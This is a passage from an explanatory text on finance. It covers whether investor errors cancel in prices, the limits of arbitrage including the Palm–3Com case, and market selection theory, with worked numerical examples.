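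Aldashev and colleagues also gave traders a confirmatory bias, so that they ignored opinions too far from their own. Either bias alone made the price less accurate, but in some simulations the two together reduced accuracy less than one alone. The model is too simple to show how often this happens in real markets, since each trader buys or sells only one unit at a time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more biases make the price less accurate.

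### Students who made poor choices at the right price

In some experiments, markets do much better than the people in them. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2017), in *Asset pricing and risk-sharing in a complete market*, had 141 finance students in Toulouse trade a stock that was equally likely to pay 120 or nothing, so its expected value was 60. Each student stated how many shares, from 0 to 4, she would trade at each price from 52 to 62. The stakes were substantial because students earned €86 on average, compared with an average monthly budget of €646.

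Sellers began with five shares and received extra income if the stock paid nothing, which gave them 600 in the good outcome and 360 in the bad one. In one version, buyers had the opposite risk, with 310 in the good outcome and 550 in the bad one. A seller who sold two shares at 60 each would have 480 in both outcomes, and a buyer who bought two would have 430 in both. Everyone could therefore eliminate their risk, so theory predicts a price of 60. In the other version, buyers started with 310 in both outcomes. Someone had to bear the risk, so theory predicts a price below 60.

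The setup made some choices worse than others, whatever a student's attitude to risk. At a price of 55, a seller who sells one share has an equal chance of ending up with 535 or 415. If she sells three, she has an equal chance of ending up with 525 or 405. About 30% of choices were worse in this way, though the figure fell from 34% in the first round to 24% in the last.

Yet the market behaved much as theory predicts. Prices averaged about 58 in the first two rounds of each version. By the last two, they averaged about 60 where the risks offset each other and 57 where they didn't. When Biais and colleagues combined all the students' choices for the version with offsetting risks, supply equaled demand at a price of 60, with almost exactly two shares traded per student.

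Biais and colleagues explain this by supposing that students chose partly at random but favoured better options. At a price of 60, selling one share and selling three give a seller the same gamble, 540 or 420. She is therefore equally likely to make either mistake, and the average number of shares sold is two.

The experiment's main limit is that the right answer, two shares, was in the middle of the 0 to 4 shares that students could trade. If everyone had picked a number at random, the average would still have been two, so the match in the number of shares is weak evidence that the students understood the market. The price of 57 is also weak evidence, because it is the midpoint of the permitted prices, where random choices would also put the average. The price of 60 is better evidence, as is the drop in demand when buyers' risks no longer offset the sellers'.

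The experiment also removed most of the causes of shared errors. Students knew the odds, couldn't watch one another trade, and had no chance to resell. Biais and colleagues suggest that real markets could depart from theory because of flaws in the markets rather than limits on people's thinking. The results are consistent with that, but the experiment excluded fashions and resale, so we can't use it to learn how they would affect the price. The errors cancelled in the price, but many students still kept risks that they could have traded away for nothing.

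### Random traders

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced people with computer programs that made random offers. Each buying program had a fixed value for the goods, and each selling program had a fixed cost. The programs' only intelligence was a rule that stopped them from trading at a loss. With that rule, they achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Without it, they achieved less and their prices were volatile.

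The rule prevents the programs from trading at a loss. If a buyer values an item at $10 and it costs the seller $6, they can trade only at a price between the two, and any such trade creates a total gain of $4. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs can accept the widest range of prices, so they tend to trade first. Gode and Sunder concluded that much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules rather than the intelligence of its traders.

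However, they measured success by who ended up with the goods, not by whether the price was right. In 1997, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders' average prices can be well away from the theoretical price when supply and demand aren't roughly symmetrical. A share market raises a more basic problem, because nobody tells investors the correct value of a share. If everyone thinks a $100 share is worth $130, a rule against paying more than they think it is worth still allows trades at $125. The experiment is good evidence that markets can cope with random offers, but we can learn almost nothing from it about errors in valuation.

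### A test for forecasts that rely on cancellation

A reader can check such a forecast with these questions:

1. **Is the error shared?** Look for something that affects many investors at once, such as a recent rise in prices, a news story or a common adviser. If there is one, estimate the average error in holdings, weighted by money, and multiply it by γσ². A shared error of 5 points moves the premium by about half a point when γ = 3 and volatility is 18%, which is a sixth of the margin in a forecast that shares will beat bonds by three points a year.
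2. **Does demand respond in a straight line?** It roughly does for errors about average returns, provided that investors can borrow and sell short. It doesn't for errors about volatility, or when pessimists can do no more than stay out. Then the forecaster needs to know how widely beliefs vary, even if they are right on average.
3. **Does following others pay?** Ask whether buyers expect to profit from the asset's payments or from selling it to someone else. If most of them plan to resell, a small group's error can spread to people who know better, and the presence of rational investors is much weaker grounds for trusting the price.

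## Working out whether informed traders correct the price

When many investors make the same error, the error stays in the price unless better-informed traders bet against them. A forecaster who relies on this correction needs to know what those traders have to do, what it costs them and how long they can keep doing it.

### Arbitrage step by step

Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* gives an example in which gold costs $100 an ounce in London and $150 in New York. Traders buy in London and sell in New York, which raises the London price and lowers the New York price until the gap closes.

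Most arbitrage takes longer and ties up money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes two futures contracts (agreements to trade at a set price on a later date) for the same German government bonds. The London contract costs DM240,000 and the Frankfurt one DM245,000.

1. The trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On the delivery date she will receive the same bonds she has to deliver, so it doesn't matter to her what the bonds are worth.
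2. She deposits DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt as security.
3. If both prices move to DM242,500, she gains DM2,500 on each contract and gets her deposits back. She has made DM5,000 on deposits of DM6,500.

But the Frankfurt price might first rise to DM250,000. The exchange then collects DM5,000 from her, although her reasoning is as good as before. She will still make her DM5,000 by the delivery date if she can pay, but otherwise she has to close the position at a loss. The real contracts also differ in their trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so even this trade carries some risk.

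### When there is no close substitute

Few assets have a near-identical substitute. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, imagine a trader who thinks technology shares are too expensive compared with oil shares, so she sells the first and buys the second. If peace in the Middle East then lowers the oil price, she loses money even if she was right. She may also be wrong, because oil shares could be cheap for a good reason she has overlooked.

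The portfolio rule gives an idea of how much the quality of a substitute matters. Suppose a trader with γ = 3 expects to earn an extra 10% over the next year as a price corrects. Under the rule, she would commit 13 times her wealth if a good substitute cancels most of the risk and leaves 5% volatility, but only 37% of her wealth, or 1/36 as much, if a poor substitute leaves 30% volatility.

Informed traders don't always correct a price, even when a good substitute is available. A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, which investors trade among themselves, so the fund's price can differ from the value of the shares it owns. In 1991, the economist Peter Fortune described the obvious trade, which is to buy the fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell the same holdings short. Yet these funds typically sold at a discount, often a large one. Nothing forces such a discount to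 close by a particular date, and it may widen first.

### Why unpredictable opinion is a risk

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, built a model in which this danger alone can keep a price wrong. A safe asset pays *r* every period and always costs 1. A second asset makes the same payments, so its fundamental value is also 1, but its supply is fixed and its price can move. Traders buy it when young and must sell it to the next generation when old.

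A fraction μ of the traders are noise traders, who trade on beliefs that carry no information about fundamental value. In period *t* they overestimate the asset's next price by ρ*ₜ*, which varies randomly around an average of ρ* with standard deviation σ*ᵨ*. The other traders are informed and make no such mistake. The price is

$$p_t = 1 + \frac{\mu(\rho_t - \rho^*)}{1+r} + \frac{\mu\rho^*}{r} - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma_\rho^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

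Here γ measures aversion to risking a given sum of money, whereas in the portfolio rule it measures aversion to risking a given share of wealth. The last column of the table below gives an example with *r* = 5%, μ = 0.5, σ*ᵨ* = 0.21 and γ = 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fundamental value | 1.00 |
| Second | Noise traders are more or less optimistic today than usual | Typically 0.10 up or down |
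| Third | Noise traders are too optimistic on average | None if ρ* = 0, or +0.10 if ρ* = 0.01 |
| Fourth | Buyers want compensation because opinion may turn before they sell | −0.20 |

In the third term, a small average error has a large effect because today's buyers expect to sell to future noise traders, who will share the optimism.

If noise traders are right on average (ρ* = 0), the asset's average price is 0.80, although it pays as much as an asset that costs 1. An informed trader who pays 0.80 can expect to have 0.85 next period, from a payment of 0.05 and a resale price of 0.80. The same money in the safe asset would grow to 0.84, so her expected gain is only 0.01. Because the resale price has a standard deviation of 0.10, she loses on the bet about 46% of the time. She buys only one unit because a second would double her expected gain but quadruple the harm from risk.

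Someone who could hold the asset forever would earn 6.25% a year instead of 5%, with no risk. The result therefore depends on traders having short horizons. De Long and colleagues point out that the price moves closer to fundamental value as horizons lengthen, but they think it is reasonable to assume short horizons because clients judge money managers often.

The errors also have to affect the whole market. If noise traders made unrelated errors about many small assets, informed traders could spread their bets and correct all the prices, which fits Samuelson's view that markets price single stocks better than they price the market as a whole. Nobody can observe μ or σ*ᵨ* directly, so the model explains how a price can stay wrong but can't forecast by how much. (Whether noise traders keep enough money to go on affecting prices is a separate question.)

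### When clients withdraw their money

Most arbitrageurs invest other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny give an example, scaled up here to a company with a million shares, each worth $100. Pessimistic traders will put only $70 million into the shares. A fund that knows the shares' true value invests all its $20 million, which brings the price to $90. Before everyone learns the true value, the pessimists may become gloomier and cut their investment to $60 million.

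| | At first | After the gap widens | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists' money in the shares | $70.0m | $60.0m | |
| Fund's money | $20.0m | $16.4m | $21.4m |
| Share price | $90.00 | $76.36 | $100.00 |
| Return from buying and waiting | 11% | 31% | |

The fund loses $3.0 million when the price falls. Its clients can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they withdraw another $0.6 million. To pay them, the fund sells about 7,900 shares at $76.36, just when the return from holding them has nearly tripled.

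In this example the forced sale is small, because clients withdraw only 20 cents for every dollar the fund loses. If they withdrew a full dollar, and the fund had still invested everything at first, it would have to sell a quarter of its shares and the price would fall to $72.

A fund that expects this can hold some money back. Shleifer and Vishny calculate that it will invest everything only if it thinks the chance of a wider gap is below 35%. At 50%, it keeps about $2.6 million in cash. The price then starts lower, at $87.43, but the fund can buy more shares if the price falls. Forced selling is therefore most likely after a fall that traders had thought improbable.

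Some funds stop clients from withdrawing for a year or more, and investors with spare cash could step in when a fund has to sell. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders can often demand repayment before clients can withdraw, and that outsiders rarely know enough about a specialised market to enter it during a crisis. Their reply seems right for obscure bonds but less convincing for shares of a large company, which thousands of professionals already follow.

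### Palm and 3Com

In March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold the public 5% of Palm, its subsidiary that made hand-held computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, since the rest of 3Com couldn't be worth less than nothing.

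Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day of trading. At the exact ratio of 1.525, the Palm shares due to each 3Com share were worth about $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth −$63 a share, or −$22 billion, although it was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* pointed this out the next day. Even so, Lamont and Thaler found that the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days, until 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved the plan.

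In theory, a trader could buy one 3Com share, sell 1.525 Palm shares short, keep the $63 difference and wait for 3Com to distribute the Palm shares she owed. But to sell Palm short she had to borrow the shares, and few were available. Most of the big holders had agreed not to lend at first, and individual investors' shares rarely reach the lending market.

Borrowing was also expensive. *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) uses a broker's records, which show fees of about 25% a year in April and as much as 60% at other times. At 60%, and with no change in Palm's share price, borrowing $145 worth of shares until December would have cost about $65, more than the trader stood to gain.

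Traders could also bet against Palm with options, but option prices had already adjusted to remove almost all the apparent profit, even though the share prices were still inconsistent. On 17 March, Palm shares cost $55.25, but a trader using options that expired in November could sell them for the equivalent of only $39.12. Calculated from six-month option prices, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share, instead of the −$16.26 implied by share prices.

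Cherkes and colleagues argue that the prices were rational. An owner of Palm shares could earn fees by lending them, whereas 3Com couldn't lend the Palm shares it held, so a traded Palm share was worth more than one inside 3Com. 3Com might also have cancelled the plan. An earlier study examined 84 cases where a parent company appeared to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of them, prices never converged.

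This explains why traders couldn't close the gap, but not why anyone paid $95 for Palm. However often people lend and resell shares, someone always ends up owning them without lending them out, and those owners earned no lending fees. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle and suggest that these owners may have doubted that 3Com would hand over the Palm shares. But such doubts were no reason to avoid options on Palm itself, which investors could use on 17 March to buy the equivalent of a Palm share for 23% less. Lamont and Thaler's explanation, that many buyers didn't know about the cheaper alternatives, is more convincing.

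Lamont and Thaler found 18 sales similar to Palm's between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company. But all six were technology companies at the height of a boom, and most shares are cheap to borrow.

### Evidence that correction works

If informed traders correct prices, a profitable pattern should fade once those traders learn about it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested this on 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to stock returns. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks that should earn the most, according to the original study, and selling short the fifth that should earn the least.

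In the periods that the original studies covered, this strategy earned an average of 0.58% a month. Its return was 26% lower than that between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication, at about 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Some of the original patterns were probably luck and would have disappeared even if no one had traded on them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the research.

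Other results support their explanation. After publication, trading in the affected stocks increased, and short selling grew in the stocks that the research had identified as overpriced. Returns stayed higher in stocks that were harder to arbitrage because they were costly to trade or their prices moved a lot for company-specific reasons. If the patterns had been rewards for risk, publication should have had little effect on returns, because investors would still have wanted the reward.

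The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff put the two declines at only about 10% and 35%. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later studied stock markets around the world and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Arbitrage may be harder elsewhere, or something else may have caused part of the American decline. Either way, a forecaster who builds on a published pattern in American stocks should expect to earn less than half of the original return.

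Professional managers' poor results are the other main evidence that the market is hard to beat. Michael Jensen found in 1968 that American mutual funds, which charge fees to pick stocks, had not outperformed the market. But when professionals own a large part of the market, they can't all beat it even if its prices are badly wrong, because many of their gains come at each other's expense.

### Unbeatable prices and correct prices

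Evidence that there are no easy profits is often weak evidence that the price is right. Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, shows that prices can be far from fundamental value even when there is no easy profit. In his example, the market's price typically differs from fundamental value by about 28%, and half of any error takes about three years to disappear.

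An error this large is almost undetectable in monthly returns. After a month with a high return, the next month's return tends to be slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.008. With fifty years of data, researchers can estimate that correlation only to within about 0.04 either way. Summers calculated that they would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the error.

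Traders have the same difficulty. Suppose a trader knows that the market is 28% too cheap. She can expect an extra return of about 6% over the next year, but yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 21%. She therefore has nearly a 40% chance of being behind at the end of the year, when her clients decide whether to leave. Even a manager who could recognise fundamental value might not be able to prove it within a normal career.

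Summers's example shows that the usual tests would miss pricing errors this large, but not that real prices contain them. The possibility is still a serious problem for the forecast that shares will beat bonds by three percentage points a year for ten years. If shares started out 28% overpriced, the correction would take about two and a half points a year off their return, which is most of the predicted advantage over bonds.

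### Checking for a substitute, short selling and time

A forecaster can judge how close traders will keep a price to its fundamental value by asking whether the asset has a close substitute, whether traders can sell it short and whether they can wait for the price to correct.

| Asset | Close substitute | Short selling | Waiting | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two futures contracts on the same bonds | Yes | Easy | Known end date, but the trader may need more cash first | Small, brief gaps |
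| Shares in a large company | Partial, such as a rival's shares | Usually cheap | No end date | Moderate errors that can last |
| A newly listed company with few shares for sale | Partial at best | Difficult or expensive | No end date unless more shares are due | Large overpricing is possible |
| The whole stock market | None | Easy, with futures | No end date | Large errors can last for years |

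The lending fee is the best evidence on short selling, because it shows what betting against the share costs. When the fee is unusually high, the price may reflect only the optimists' opinions. The fee is much less useful for judging the risk that a share is too cheap, since traders can correct that by buying.

Whether traders can wait depends on whose money they are using and how soon the owners or lenders can demand it back. Hombert and Thesmar's model in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage* predicts that traders who arrange stable funding in advance will recover better from losses than traders who don't. A market where most of the informed money comes from traders with stable funding should be safer to forecast, but their funding is most likely to run out after large losses, when prices are furthest from fundamental value.

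## Working out whether investors who err lose their influence

An investor who keeps making bad bets loses money to the people who take the other side, and so has less influence on prices. If this happens quickly, a forecaster can ignore her errors even when arbitrage fails to correct them. Economists have proved that it happens eventually under fairly strict conditions, but for errors about the stock market as a whole, it usually takes decades.

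### From firms to forecasters

Economists first made this argument about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian pointed out that "maximum profit" has no clear meaning when the future is uncertain, and that a firm survives by doing better than its rivals rather than by meeting an absolute standard. A year later Stephen Enke concluded that economists could predict the combined behaviour of firms as if each knew how to maximise its long-run profits. Friedman relied partly on the same argument to defend unrealistic models, but he allowed that outsiders could keep a failing business going by putting money into it.

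Cootner applied the argument to people who forecast share prices, and Fama defined a superior analyst as one who consistently gains more than the market. But Blume and Easley, who trace this history, point out that for decades nobody checked whether the argument was right. It can be wrong even for firms. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise the expected value of their future dividends almost surely fail eventually, whereas firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving for ever.

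### Two investors and a coin

Suppose Carla and Dan start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin. Carla believes heads has a 50% chance, and Dan believes it has a 60% chance. They can buy one asset that pays $1 after heads and another that pays $1 after tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their money between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. Carla puts 50% of her money into the heads asset, and Dan puts 60% of his. The price of the heads asset is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth, so it starts at 55 cents.

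After heads, Dan's wealth relative to Carla's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After tails, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.8 = -0.0204 \text{ a round}$$

and Dan's relative wealth typically halves every ln 2 / 0.0204, or 34 rounds.

The 0.0204 is the relative entropy of Dan's beliefs, a measure of how far they are from the truth. If outcome *s* has a true probability *q* and Dan believes it is *b*, the relative entropy is

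$$I = \sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{b_s} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.0204$$

Correct beliefs have a relative entropy of zero. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) derive the general rule that when two investors with fixed beliefs bet this way, their relative wealth changes at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies. Small errors cost very little, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error. If Dan believed 55% instead of 60%, his relative wealth would take 138 rounds to halve.

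After 100 rounds, Dan typically has 13% as much wealth as Carla, and the price of heads is about 51 cents. But he still has a 14% chance of being the richer of the two. His average relative wealth across all possible outcomes does not fall, because (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, and a few very lucky runs offset the many in which he falls behind.

Blume and Easley point out that wealth in this market shifts between investors just as a statistician's probabilities shift between their beliefs. After one head, Dan owns 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%, of the wealth. A statistician who began by giving the two beliefs equal probability would now give Dan's a probability of 54.5%. Selection can fail for the same reason that a statistician can't settle on a belief that wasn't among those considered. If nobody in the market is right, the wealth goes to whoever is closest, and the price stays wrong.

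### The theorems and their conditions

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that among equally patient investors, only those with correct expectations survive if anyone has them. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to a wide class of economies that meet three conditions:

- **Complete markets.** Investors can bet on every outcome separately.
- **Bounded resources.** The economy's total resources neither grow without limit nor shrink towards nothing.
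- **Equal patience.** Investors give the same weight to future spending compared with present spending.

Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. When people can bet on everything, Carla will have bought more than Dan of the assets that pay off in outcomes she thought more likely than he did. Over a long run, most of the outcomes that occur are ones she thought more likely, so the value of an extra dollar to Dan keeps rising relative to its value to Carla. Because total resources are bounded, Carla can't become so rich that a dollar is worthless to her. A dollar must therefore become enormously valuable to Dan, which happens only if he has almost nothing to spend.

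Investors who learn from results do better than stubborn ones. Suppose Dan starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely and updates as the coin lands. If exactly half the tosses are heads, he has 12% as much as Carla after 100 rounds, about the same as if he had stuck to 60%. After 400 rounds he has 6%, compared with 0.03% if he had stuck to 60%. Easley and colleagues show that even a learner's share of the wealth eventually shrinks towards zero if he competes with someone who knows the odds, but by then his beliefs are so nearly right that losing him barely changes the price.

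### Why the highest average return doesn't win

An investor who maximises expected value can have correct beliefs and still be wiped out. If a coin toss has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so an expected-value maximiser bets everything on every toss. The table uses the results for 25 tosses, starting from $1 million, in Elm Wealth's *Audiobook Companion PDF* (2023), with a last row for someone who bets everything.

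| Share of wealth staked | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.46 million | $1.64 million |
| 20% | $1.65 million | $2.67 million |
| 40% | $0.94 million | $6.85 million |
| 100% | $0 | $95 million |

The $95 million average comes entirely from the one player in about 350,000 who wins all 25 tosses. If the game continues, that player will eventually lose everything too.

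Typical wealth grows fastest at a stake of 20%. The growth rate is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 2% a round. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. If a bet pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked and wins with probability *p*, the rule is to stake

$$p - \frac{1-p}{b}$$

of one's wealth. Here that is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. Anyone with logarithmic utility would choose the same stake.

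The odds in a share market change as wealth moves between investors, but a version of the rule still applies. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if a single investor uses the rule with the fastest expected growth in her share of wealth, she ends up owning everything. The winning rule is to save at least as large a share as anyone else and to divide it among outcomes by their true probabilities, as Carla does. A cautious investor with equally correct beliefs can lose out to her by choosing a safer portfolio, if both save the same share. (In the later theorem caution does no such harm, because investors also choose how much to save.)

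De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that noise traders might survive as a group even if nearly all of them fail, because a few get rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Their model of how noise traders affect prices can't be used to test this, since it fixes the number of noise traders in advance. Blume and Easley reply that the argument works only for an infinitely large group. A simulation by Collins illustrates this, although it wasn't designed to. In it, 10,000 people start with $100 and repeatedly stake everything on the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%. After 100 rounds their average wealth was $16,697, and one person owned 70% of the total. After 1,000 rounds the average was $24, although the expected value was more than $10²³. In any real group, even the lucky few eventually lose their gains. But 100 rounds is a long time if each round is a year, so De Long and colleagues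 may still be right over the periods that people forecast.

### Growth rates as an explanation of choice

Peters and Gell-Mann's proposal to replace utility with growth comes from ergodicity economics, a school that also uses growth to explain how people actually choose. A quantity is ergodic if its average across many people equals its average for one person over a long time. Wealth that compounds isn't ergodic, and Peters argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that economists have gone wrong by treating it as if it were. If people maximise growth, as *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* proposes, economists don't need to assume different tastes for risk. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) present experimental evidence for this idea in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*.

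Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people maximise the growth of their wealth. A person who does so when wealth compounds should accept an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11 if she has more than €110, yet 88% of students in Rotterdam refused that bet. She should also accept if her wealth grows by addition, because she would then care only about expected value. If her wealth compounds and shares have a 5% premium and 18% volatility, she should borrow to put 154% of her savings in shares, which very few households do.

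Samuelson's objection, that a long horizon gives a cautious person no reason to maximise growth, concerns what people ought to choose. An investor who follows the Kelly rule for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than if she had staked any other fixed share of her wealth. But suppose she has γ = 3 and is offered the 60% coin. Her best stake is about 7%, which is as good for her as a certain gain of 0.7% a round. The Kelly stake of 20% is as bad for her as a certain loss of 2% a round. Playing longer doesn't help. Over 25 rounds, the Kelly stake is as bad for her as losing 40% of her wealth for certain, because she dislikes the small chance of a disaster more than she likes the large chance of finishing ahead.

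The objection does not contradict the selection results, because those results predict who ends up with the money, and a person can reasonably care about other things.

### Patience and risk aversion

If some investors are more patient than others, the one with the most accurate beliefs may not win. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index:

$$\text{survival index} = \ln(\text{patience}) - \text{relative entropy of beliefs}$$

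Patience here is the weight a person gives to spending one period from now, compared with spending today. With logarithmic utility, it is also the share of her wealth that she saves each period. If a person's index is below the highest in the market, her share of total wealth shrinks toward zero.

Suppose Carla saves 96% of her wealth each round and Dan saves 99%. Carla's index is ln 0.96, or −0.041. Dan's is ln 0.99 − 0.0204, or −0.030. Dan's wealth relative to Carla's now typically doubles every 67 rounds, although he is still wrong about the coin. He loses about 2% a round relative to her through bad bets but gains about 3% because she spends more. In the long run he owns nearly all the wealth, and the price of heads settles at 60 cents.

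Risk aversion matters too if the economy keeps growing. Blume and Easley's calculation then also subtracts γ times the growth rate. People with a high γ get little extra benefit from a dollar when they are already rich, so if they expect to be richer later, they prefer to spend more now. If the coin lands once a year and the economy grows by 2% a year, an investor with γ = 1.5 who believes the probability is 60% will outlast an equally patient investor with γ = 3 who knows the true probability.

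Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, uses an index that also combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion, and the investor with the lowest value wins. Yan found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor dominate the market while remaining substantially wrong. This is a serious problem for the selection argument, because real investors presumably differ in patience.

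### How long selection takes

Even among investors with identical preferences, Yan's calibrations show selection to be "excessively slow". A simple calculation gives an idea of the time involved. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility trade a broad share index with 18% volatility. One knows the average return and the other always overestimates it by the same amount. The relative entropy is half the square of the error divided by volatility, so the mistaken investor's relative wealth typically halves in

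$$1.4 \times \left(\frac{\text{volatility}}{\text{error}}\right)^2 \text{ years}$$

| Error about the yearly return | Time for relative wealth to halve | Chance of being ahead after 10 years | Chance of being ahead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 449 years | 46% | 42% |
| 2 points | 112 years | 43% | 35% |
| 5 points | 18 years | 33% | 16% |
| 10 points | 4.5 years | 19% | 2% |

An investor who is wrong by 5 points every year for a decade still has a one-in-three chance of ending up richer than an investor who was right.

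Selection can be much faster when investors make many separate bets. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a model with many assets, in which an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of her wealth in about 25 years. This is probably because the losses from separate errors add up. A 1-point error about one asset takes 449 years to halve an investor's relative wealth, but the same error about each of 50 unrelated assets would take only 9 years. Selection should therefore remove mistaken beliefs about individual companies much sooner than those about the whole market.

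Mild optimism may even make an investor's wealth grow faster. In the market where γ = 3 and the premium is 5.8%, ordinary investors hold 60% of their wealth in shares, far less than a growth maximiser would. An optimist who holds 66% is a little closer to the growth-maximising amount, and her wealth grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than theirs if she saves as much as they do. De Long and colleagues made a similar point about overconfident traders in 1991. Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues' model held prices fixed. If optimists owned most of the wealth, they would push prices up and reduce their own returns. That is a good objection to the claim that optimists take over the market, but it gives a forecaster no reason to expect them to disappear.

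### Influence without wealth

An investor who has lost nearly all her money can still affect prices if she bets on events that are unlikely but very important. Suppose the stock market will make a single payment of $100, or $1 if there is a disaster. The true chance of disaster is one in 10,000. If everyone has logarithmic utility and knows this, the market costs as much as 99 safe bonds that each pay $1.

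If a pessimist who thinks disaster has a 50% chance holds 1% of the wealth, the price of the market falls to about 66 bonds. She spends half her money on claims that pay only in a disaster, while the others spend almost nothing on them. If the disaster happened, she would own 98% of what was left. Her beliefs therefore largely determine what a dollar paid in a disaster costs today. Since a safe bond also pays in a disaster, she makes bonds more expensive relative to shares.

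Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show that this kind of influence can last a very long time. In their main example, the market makes one payment after 400 years. The payment's expected size grows by 12% a year, but one of the two investors, a pessimist, thinks it shrinks by about 1% a year. After 100 years she typically has less than a hundred-billionth of the other investor's wealth. Yet the volatility of the share price is around 90% over a wide range of outcomes, compared with 18% if either investor were alone in the market. When the payment is very far off, her influence lasts for about the first third of the time until it is made, or about the first two thirds if her error is only about 3 percentage points a year.

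The example is extreme because nobody spends until the final date, so almost all of the value depends on the distant future. A later paper, *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009), lets investors spend along the way and uses a stricter definition of influence. If investors differ only in their beliefs, the mistaken ones lose both their wealth and their influence, provided that either total resources or relative risk aversion (γ) stays within bounds. Even then, some long-lived assets may be mispriced. This effect therefore matters to a forecaster mainly for very long-term assets and for contracts that pay out in a crash.

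### When mistaken investors persist

Complete markets are the least realistic of the three conditions. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors can buy only one asset. The asset doubles in value each period, but one investor wrongly believes that it triples. She saves more as a result, and she never loses money on her mistake because no asset lets the other investor bet against her. They begin with equal wealth, and ten periods later the investor with correct beliefs has 1.7% of their combined wealth. The example depends on both having γ = 0.5. With γ = 3, a person who expects a higher return saves less, so the optimist's share of wealth would shrink toward zero instead.

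Other models let mistaken investors survive for different reasons:

- **Simple rules.** Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2017) study investors who keep a fixed share of their wealth in each asset, based on the dividends they expect. Investors with different beliefs generally coexist in the long run, and prices keep fluctuating.
- **Opposite errors.** In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, investors with opposite biases can both survive if they give enough weight to the market's view. Prices never settle, but the market's view is more accurate than any of the investors' own fixed beliefs.
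- **Shared crashes.** In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), rational investors all hold the same diversified portfolio, so a severe crash eliminates all of them at once. Each irrational investor picks a single asset at random. Any one of them is more likely to fail than a rational investor, but some always survive the crash.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models a market where disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of others, who in turn benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined trading produces. Each approach does best when it is rare, so neither disappears. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined traders end up with 37.5% of the market. Removing their extra costs, as cheaper trading software might, raises their share to 62.5%. The model is plausible, but Zhang assumes each group's benefits instead of deriving them from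 trades and prices, so the percentages are only illustrative.

Investors can survive in a market without influencing its prices. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 result by Scott Condie about investors who aren't sure of the odds and plan for the worst of several possibilities. When these investors compete with others who know the odds, they either vanish or avoid all risk, and either way they have no effect on prices in the long run. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) also largely supports the selection argument, even though its investors differ in beliefs, patience, risk aversion and habits.

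### The time scale a forecaster can use

The number of independent bets matters more than the number of years. An investor who holds a share index for ten years has made something closer to one bet than to many. But if Dan made his bet against Carla every trading day, his relative wealth would typically halve in about seven weeks. Selection can therefore work within a year or two on people who trade short-lived contracts with their own money and can't top up their accounts from their wages.

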